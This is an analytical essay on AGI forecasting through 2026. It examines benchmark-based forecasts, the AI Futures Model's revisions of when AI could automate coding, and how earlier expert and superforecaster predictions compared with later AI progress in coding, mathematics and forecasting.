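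This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A straight line fits any two points, and the three components whose scores had not changed (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) would have to start rising. If they stayed the same and every other component reached full marks, the total score would stop at 77%. The line passes 77% in about March 2027, and all further progress would have to come from those three.

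Memory storage is the hardest of the three to predict. To score above 95%, a system must lose fewer than five points, so it needs more than half the marks for memory storage even if it is perfect at everything else. Khoja gives an 80% chance of such a score by the end of 2030, so he must give at least an 80% chance of that much progress on memory storage by then. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that some other component keeps the score too low, he must put the chance for memory storage at about 89%.

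Khoja and Hiscott's categories cannot supply such a figure because they have no durations attached. The term "standard breakthrough" describes how big an advance will look afterwards, not when researchers will make it. Suppose the breakthrough has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. For an 80% chance that it happens between October 2025 and the end of 2030, the average wait would have to be about 3.2 years. That allows no time for turning the discovery into a product.

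Khoja and Hiscott give some reasons to expect the memory problem to be solved soon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all recently talked about memory, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought that ideas close to existing ones, such as updating a model's weights while it reads, might solve the problem. Attention from rich companies makes a solution more likely, but the companies also have an interest in sounding optimistic.

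The memory tests are also much easier than learning a job. They include recalling a shopping list, summarising the ending of a story from the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn as well as a human employee does over six months. Someone could accept his date and still expect AI to pass most of these tests by 2028.

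The memory score depends heavily on whether notes count. An agent that saved its conversations as text files could plausibly earn most of the six points for remembering stories and exact wording. With two more for remembering a user's preferences and procedures, it would pass the halfway mark without any breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts and search tools hide the lack of a real memory. But their tasks describe what a system should be able to do, and strict and lenient graders could give the same agent very different scores.

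Nobody can yet check the forecast against a series of scores, because in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the straight line had held, the best models would score about 73% by December 2026. The ARC results make it plausible that reasoning would add three points, but the other thirteen would have to come from components such as vision, working memory and memory storage.

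In a note accompanying a repost of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja has since written that "the latest batch of models makes me more confident in the forecast" and repeated the same two probabilities. The note includes no new AGI Score and does not mention memory, so it shows that he still holds his opinion but adds little that anyone else could use.

In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd expected newer models working as agents to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but not to reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a test. At the time, he thought AI was worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at running a vending machine while somebody tried to cheat it. An AI could do well on all ten components separately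 and still be poor at combining them.

### What the average hides

A plain average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence doesn't work this way, since people need working memory in order to reason and long-term memory in order to learn. Fourati replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

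Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a component's score out of 100, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40.

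Fourati's measure is the mean of all these averages as p runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on it and GPT-5 scores 24%, which would put GPT-5 about a quarter of the way to AGI rather than more than halfway.

The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead, the plain average would have risen by a tenth of a percentage point, but Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to about 36%. That increase of half would overstate how much more capable the model had become.

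Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. The match was probably a coincidence. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on that test, but a system with nine perfect components and no memory storage would still score under 40% on Fourati's measure.

The objection still holds for scores in the middle of the range. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. "Halfway to AGI" is a poor description of GPT-5 because the missing half includes memory storage, which almost every job requires.

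The objection weakens Khoja's forecast much less, because the choice of average hardly matters once a system reaches his threshold of 95%. A system with that score on the plain average has at least 50% in every component, and even if all its lost points were in one component, it would score about 93% on Fourati's measure.

Weaknesses inside a component are harder to exclude. Fourati recalculated each of GPT-5's components from its parts and found that reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, while hearing and vision fell almost to zero. A system can score above 95% and still have such a weakness. Avoiding hallucinations is worth four points, so a system that earned none of them but did everything else perfectly would score 96%. It would meet Khoja's threshold, though few employers would trust it to work alone.

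### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a different way to compare AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The paper leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but proposes measuring it separately.

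They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Test the AI on many private tasks for each faculty, and have an independent group check the tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
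3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the AI outperforms.

The result is a separate percentile for each of the ten abilities instead of one total, so a high score on one ability can't hide a low score on another. An AI above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each.

That is a high standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven. An AI could fall short of this standard and still be as capable overall as most of the people in the sample.

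Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including tools and anything else its developer has built around the model, and judge what it can do regardless of how it does it. An agent that remembers a client's preferences by writing them in a file would get credit for remembering them. This is probably the better rule for forecasting what AI will be able to do at work, but makes it harder to tell whether a high score comes from the model or the software around it.

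The paper contains profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. A leading AI company was therefore still asking the public for good ways to measure whether AI could learn, five months after Khoja made a forecast that depended on AI learning to store new memories.

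## December 2025 to August 2026: forecasting models revised

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two models that titotal had criticised with a new one, the AI Futures Model. Its forecasters revised their dates in April and August 2026, each time explaining which inputs they had changed. Their main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers.

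| Version | Main change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI speeds up its own development less than in the earlier model | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizons double faster, and Kokotajlo requires a shorter one | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue join the time horizon as methods | November 2027 | January 2030 |

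### The December model

In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over coding. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. They plot the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if investment or chip production slows.

In the second stage, AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends partly on how good its taste already is when it masters coding and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company down. Additional AI programmers are of limited use if their experiments have to wait for chips.

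The third stage starts once AI does all the research. Better taste makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI better at research, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs, improving taste alone made each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, although extra computing power could keep progress going.

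This model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier time-horizon model. With Lifland's median inputs, the earlier model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth in time horizons accelerated, and September 2028 if it didn't. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the larger difference, of about five years, as follows:

- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on its own development before it masters coding.
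- One year came from slower expected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting computing power for experiments, which the earlier model had ignored.
- One year came from new estimates of other inputs, mainly those for the time horizon.

The two-year item was partly a mistake. In episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the earlier model assumed an AI that doubles researchers' speed would permanently double the rate of progress. But researchers who work twice as fast also use up the easy discoveries twice as fast. Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that makes research a million times faster. It would transform research today, but it would make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they can be.

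Only about seven months of the five-year change came from time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. The rest came mostly from the forecasters thinking harder about their model. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also suggests that other mistakes could shift the forecast by a couple of years.

### The required time horizon

New evidence about AI mattered more in April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), recent models had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

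We can compare the two changes with a simplified calculation that assumes AI starts with an 80% horizon of two hours, a working year has 2,000 hours, and each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 11.6 | 64 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 11.6 | 46 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10 | 40 months |

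The faster doubling time shortens the forecast by about a year and a half, and the lower requirement shortens it by about another half a year. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in total, because doublings in his model get easier as horizons grow, which makes it less sensitive to both inputs.

Unlike the doubling time, which is an estimate of something METR measures, the required horizon is a judgement about gaps. A forecaster who thinks real projects are much harder than METR's tidy tasks has to set a longer required horizon to allow for everything the tasks leave out. Lifland and Jurkovic's gap table gave several of these difficulties their own rows, but the new model combines them into one number.

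Estimates of that number vary widely. Lifland's estimate in December was 125 years, far longer than any assignment a programmer is given. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, a reader who is a physicist suggested that one month at 80% reliability might be enough. At one doubling every four months, going from one month to 125 years would take about ten and a half doublings, or three and a half years.

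Another reader argued for a lower requirement because METR tests models with fairly simple, general-purpose software. A company could build tools that split a huge project into small pieces and check each one, so its AI might not need such a long horizon. The forecasters replied that the concern was valid and that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable, but they hadn't done so because they doubted it would make enough difference. Splitting up a project is itself difficult, however, so the ability the AI lacks may then be planning rather than programming.

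### Whether doublings get easier

The model is even more sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Lifland gave this a 90% chance in the new model, double the figure in the old one. To choose the rate, he wrote down how hard he thought various increases in task length would be, without looking at the dates they implied, and picked the curve that best fitted those judgments. He also gave some weight to past data.

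Kokotajlo's argument for acceleration starts from a graph with two lines, which show how much a person and an AI accomplish as they spend longer on a task. The AI's line starts higher because the AI knows more, but the person's line is steeper and eventually crosses it. The crossing point is the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at long projects, its line becomes steeper and the lines cross later. Once the lines are equally steep, they never cross, and the horizon is infinite.

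The physicist objected that any real system is finite. Chess programs overtook people long ago, but they have kept improving at about the same rate and still have finite ratings. He thought AI would probably become superhuman at coding while its time horizon kept growing at an ordinary exponential rate. Kokotajlo agreed that this was reasonable if one also lowered the time horizon required for superhuman coding, and said anyone could enter both assumptions into the model.

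Changing only one of them makes a large difference. Lifland's 125-year horizon is about 17 doublings from a two-hour horizon. Those doublings take 93 months if each takes 5.5 months, but only 46 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. The full model makes the slower path even longer because it also includes a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

Thomas Kwa found that this one input could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, concludes that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the input. titotal's earlier finding that very different curves fit the same data supports this conclusion.

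### METR's simpler model

Kwa's alternative has 8 inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do, from two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human labour and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation spreads after that. σ is the logistic function, as in METR's time-horizon curve.

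L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, people can spend twice as long on each of the others, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as long.

The date is fairly easy to estimate by hand. Kwa thought AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Starting from the middle of his ranges, AI needs about two million times more effective compute to reach 99%. He assumed that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The full simulation gives a median of late 2032, partly because computing power and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

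Most of Kwa's simplifications were meant to be cautious. In his model, AI never automates everything, and time horizons are left out, so they can't grow to infinity. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down. But he spent only about 15 hours on the note and gave little weight to the exact date, because he had not thought much about the inputs. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on earlier years, since AI had automated so little research before 2025.

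The simpler model is useful because it gives a date in the early 2030s without the larger model's most doubtful input. But it still assumes that more effective compute will automate the last tasks in the same regular way as the earlier ones. If 5% of research tasks required an ability that present methods can't supply, automation would stop at 95% and multiply human labour by only 20, however much effective compute the company had. Kwa names the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties.

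### Forecasting from coding uplift

In December, Kokotajlo had written that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, would be a much better trend than the time horizon if anyone had good data on it. Coding uplift is more clearly connected to the milestone, because an AI that can replace programmers must already be able to speed them up enormously.

In August, the forecasters made uplift their preferred method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's three inputs as an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1). That amount therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

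log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027 (15 months away), and a doubling time of 8 months gives June 2029 (34 months away).

The required uplift affects the forecast less than the required time horizon did. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, and a requirement of 100 adds only a year. The present uplift matters more, as the table shows for a requirement of 20.

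| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

All but one of these dates fall within the decade. The full model uses the same kind of inputs but also allows for changes in computing power and staff. In that model, uplift grows faster as the Automated Coder approaches.

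### How fast programmers really were

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. The figure comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025. Fifty-seven experienced open-source developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both results were compatible with no speed-up.

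METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than the study measured. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The developers and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the study.

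One of the higher estimates came from a survey of technical staff at Anthropic, who put their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview at around four times what it would be without AI. Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that the company hadn't published the survey question. He guessed a multiplier of about 1.75 for engineering work. If he believed the fourfold figure, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years away.

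Some of this disagreement may come from different meanings of uplift. Making every programmer twice as fast helps much more than hiring twice as many, because extra people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. In the AI Futures Model, doubling the number of programmers speeds up coding by a factor of only about 1.4 (the square root of two). If the present uplift of 2 meant twice as many programmers, while the required uplift of 20 meant programmers twenty times as fast, the simple forecast would be about six months too early.

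Evidence from actual output suggests that the figure of 2 was not far too high. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code as before 2025. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding had been about half of a researcher's work, which implies that researchers became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if the new code was as useful as the old. After allowing for wordier and less useful code, he estimated about 2.5. This estimate covers researchers' whole jobs, so it can't simply replace the coding figure. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with it.

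The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

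The forecasters argue that staff who exaggerate their uplift by a steady amount would not distort the doubling time much. But the error can be larger than the entire gain that staff first reported. In METR's study from early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. If Anthropic's staff were similarly mistaken in their first survey, true uplift was below 1, and there was no gain from which to calculate a doubling time. The uplift method replaces an arbitrary requirement with a more sensible one, but it relies on a trend that nobody has measured properly. METR could have tracked that trend by repeating its experiment every few months, but fewer developers are willing to work without AI as it gets more useful.

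### Revenue, and agreement between methods

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of AI ability, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They project the index forward to estimate when revenue will reach the level they expect at the arrival of an Automated Coder.

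Choosing that level is again a matter of judgement. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion, growing sixfold a year. A forecaster who expects the Automated Coder to arrive when revenue reaches $1 trillion would predict it in 20 months, while one who expects it at $5 trillion would predict it in 31 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used a rate of five to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

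All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, even though he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. Lifland and colleagues found this "somewhat encouraging" and became slightly more confident. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

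The agreement between the three methods deserves only a little weight. A person who feels that AI is close to replacing programmers will tend to choose a short required horizon, a high present uplift and a modest revenue target, even without calculating the dates they produce. The methods also use the same projections of computing power and staff, so a mistake in those would affect every date. Agreement would mean more if a different person had set the inputs for each method.

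The forecasters' estimates differed much more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods. After adjustments, their median dates for the arrival of the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

### Adjustments for what the models leave out

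Part of that difference comes from adjustments the forecasters make by hand. In December, Lifland's model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain mistakes or omit limitations that nobody had thought of. He had made a similar adjustment earlier in 2025, from December 2028 to 2030, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate.

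Lifland also allowed for a shortage of training data. In the model, data improves in step with algorithms, which may not hold where developers cannot generate their own practice problems. He guessed that modeling data properly would lengthen the forecast somewhat.

In August he kept both adjustments. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo barely changed his result, moving it a month earlier because events were following *AI 2027* fairly closely.

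For AGI in the fuller sense, Lifland adjusts the model's forecast in the opposite direction. In January 2026, his median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, according to the AI Futures Project. The model doesn't include AI designing better chips or automating the wider economy, and he expected both to shorten the time between an Automated Coder and a TED-AI.

The model has no separate input for continual learning either. Replying to a reader early in the year, Kokotajlo guessed that AI might mostly have this ability by January 2029 or 2030, and would probably gain it shortly before AGI. He added that he was very uncertain.

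## October 2026: earlier forecasts scored

By autumn 2026, eighteen months had passed since Todd made his case for AGI by about 2030 and *AI 2027* was published. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

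### The panel and its errors

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe recruiting 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament to forecast world events, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

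| Measure | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with checkable answers | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
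| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% when the panel answered, and only 23% of the experts thought AI would most likely reach 90% by the end of 2030. AI reached 90% about a year after the panel answered.

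The programming forecast failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts' figure for 2030 soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. Two lucky solutions can raise the score by 13 percentage points, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from FrontierMath.

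Many panellists may have assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, METR's average rate since 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the best 80% horizon at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Reaching the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, which matches that rate. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by December, close to Todd's forecast. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

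The median expert predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. Extending even the slow trend from 1.5 hours gives autumn 2027, so the experts must either have expected progress to slow or not have extended the trend at all.

Todd had made a milder version of the same mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also misread low benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so the comparable gain for a model at 10% is to reach 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025.

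Revenue is the only measure on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic, though most other people's forecasts were far too low. In an AI Digest survey analysed by Epoch AI, 421 forecasters predicted at the start of 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by December, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

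The same 421 people did much better on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on METR's RE-Bench and a little too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Their worst benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they predicted 62% and AI scored 82%. Some of those who explained their answers had judged by how hard the challenges looked and ignored the trend. This slightly favours trend extrapolation, though the group was more inclined than most people to expect rapid progress. AI Digest recruited mostly from its own followers, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

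Todd's claim that superforecasters did worse than experts fits an older tournament better than it fits LEAP, where the two groups usually gave similar answers. In the older tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups about several AI benchmarks and about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI won in 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

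Company leaders' predictions are harder to score because they are vaguer and many are not yet due. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That did not happen, since the best models of spring 2026 still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, all of which people can solve. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his prediction is not due for another year.

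Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's outer date was three years away when he gave it, so this rule gives a range from the end of 2027 to the start of 2034. The rule worked for short-range promises, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error came from AI researchers. More than 1,000 of them answered a new round of the survey that AI Impacts' *FAQ* traces back to 2016, in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

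AI solved another within 21 months. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

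OpenAI's models also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a third Millennium problem. They proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months; the previous record for a whole year was four.

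2054 looks odd even without these results, because the previous round's median for machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047. Together, the dates imply that AI will surpass mathematicians at everything they do seven years before it solves one of their famous problems. The respondents were different people, but neither date looks calculated, and the order suggests that respondents thought of a famous problem as remote and chose a remote date.

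LEAP's members explained their reasoning, which makes their errors easier to learn from. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that those who gave low probabilities tended to point to abilities AI lacked. They wrote that such problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that language models can only recombine known techniques. Several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture, perhaps with symbolic reasoning. Those who gave high probabilities cited rising scores on FrontierMath and in the Olympiad. They also cited Demis Hassabis, who had said that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems within a year and a half. He was roughly right about the date, but OpenAI solved one first.

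The argument from missing abilities did badly here. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI invented a completely new construction for its proof. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade, so AI did not succeed mainly by searching for them.

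But extending benchmark trends would not have given the right date either, because nobody knew what FrontierMath score corresponded to solving a Millennium problem. Todd, who trusted trends more than most, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. This was his worst forecast. He had assumed a large gap, which the benchmarks did not measure, between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small or quick to close. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who expected the results. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy."

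Some low forecasts were more defensible. The Clay Institute requires at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding a prize, and several panellists thought this ruled out an officially recognised solution by 2027. Their forecasts were about the institute's procedure, so they can't be used to infer the panellists' view of AI.

### When AI would match the best forecasters

A trend gave a much better date for AI's own skill at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts. The institute had been testing both on real questions about the news. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if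 the event occurred, 0 if not), so that lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081, the best model scored 0.101, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year:

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 ≈ 1.25 years

Counting from October 2025, this gives a date around the start of 2027. The institute's own estimate was late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result in July 2026. A separate contest produced a fairly similar result. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually, so the very best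 people may be slightly ahead.

This was a fair test of the two methods, because a forecaster had argued the opposite case from a missing ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls arguing a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool, since they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. He has dropped the argument, citing the maths results. The trend had an advantage that trends towards AGI lack, because it directly measured the skill in question and the human score supplied the threshold.

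### How closely events followed *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but it took six months, a pace of about a third.

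In February 2026 the forecasters estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 compared with 85% in the scenario. The time horizon kept pace with a central run of the group's original model, but progressed at only 0.66 times the pace in the group's publicised graph, which contained an error. Coding uplift was behind, mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate for early 2025.

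With later data, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90% in August. But averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February, so the choice of average mattered about as much as the new results.

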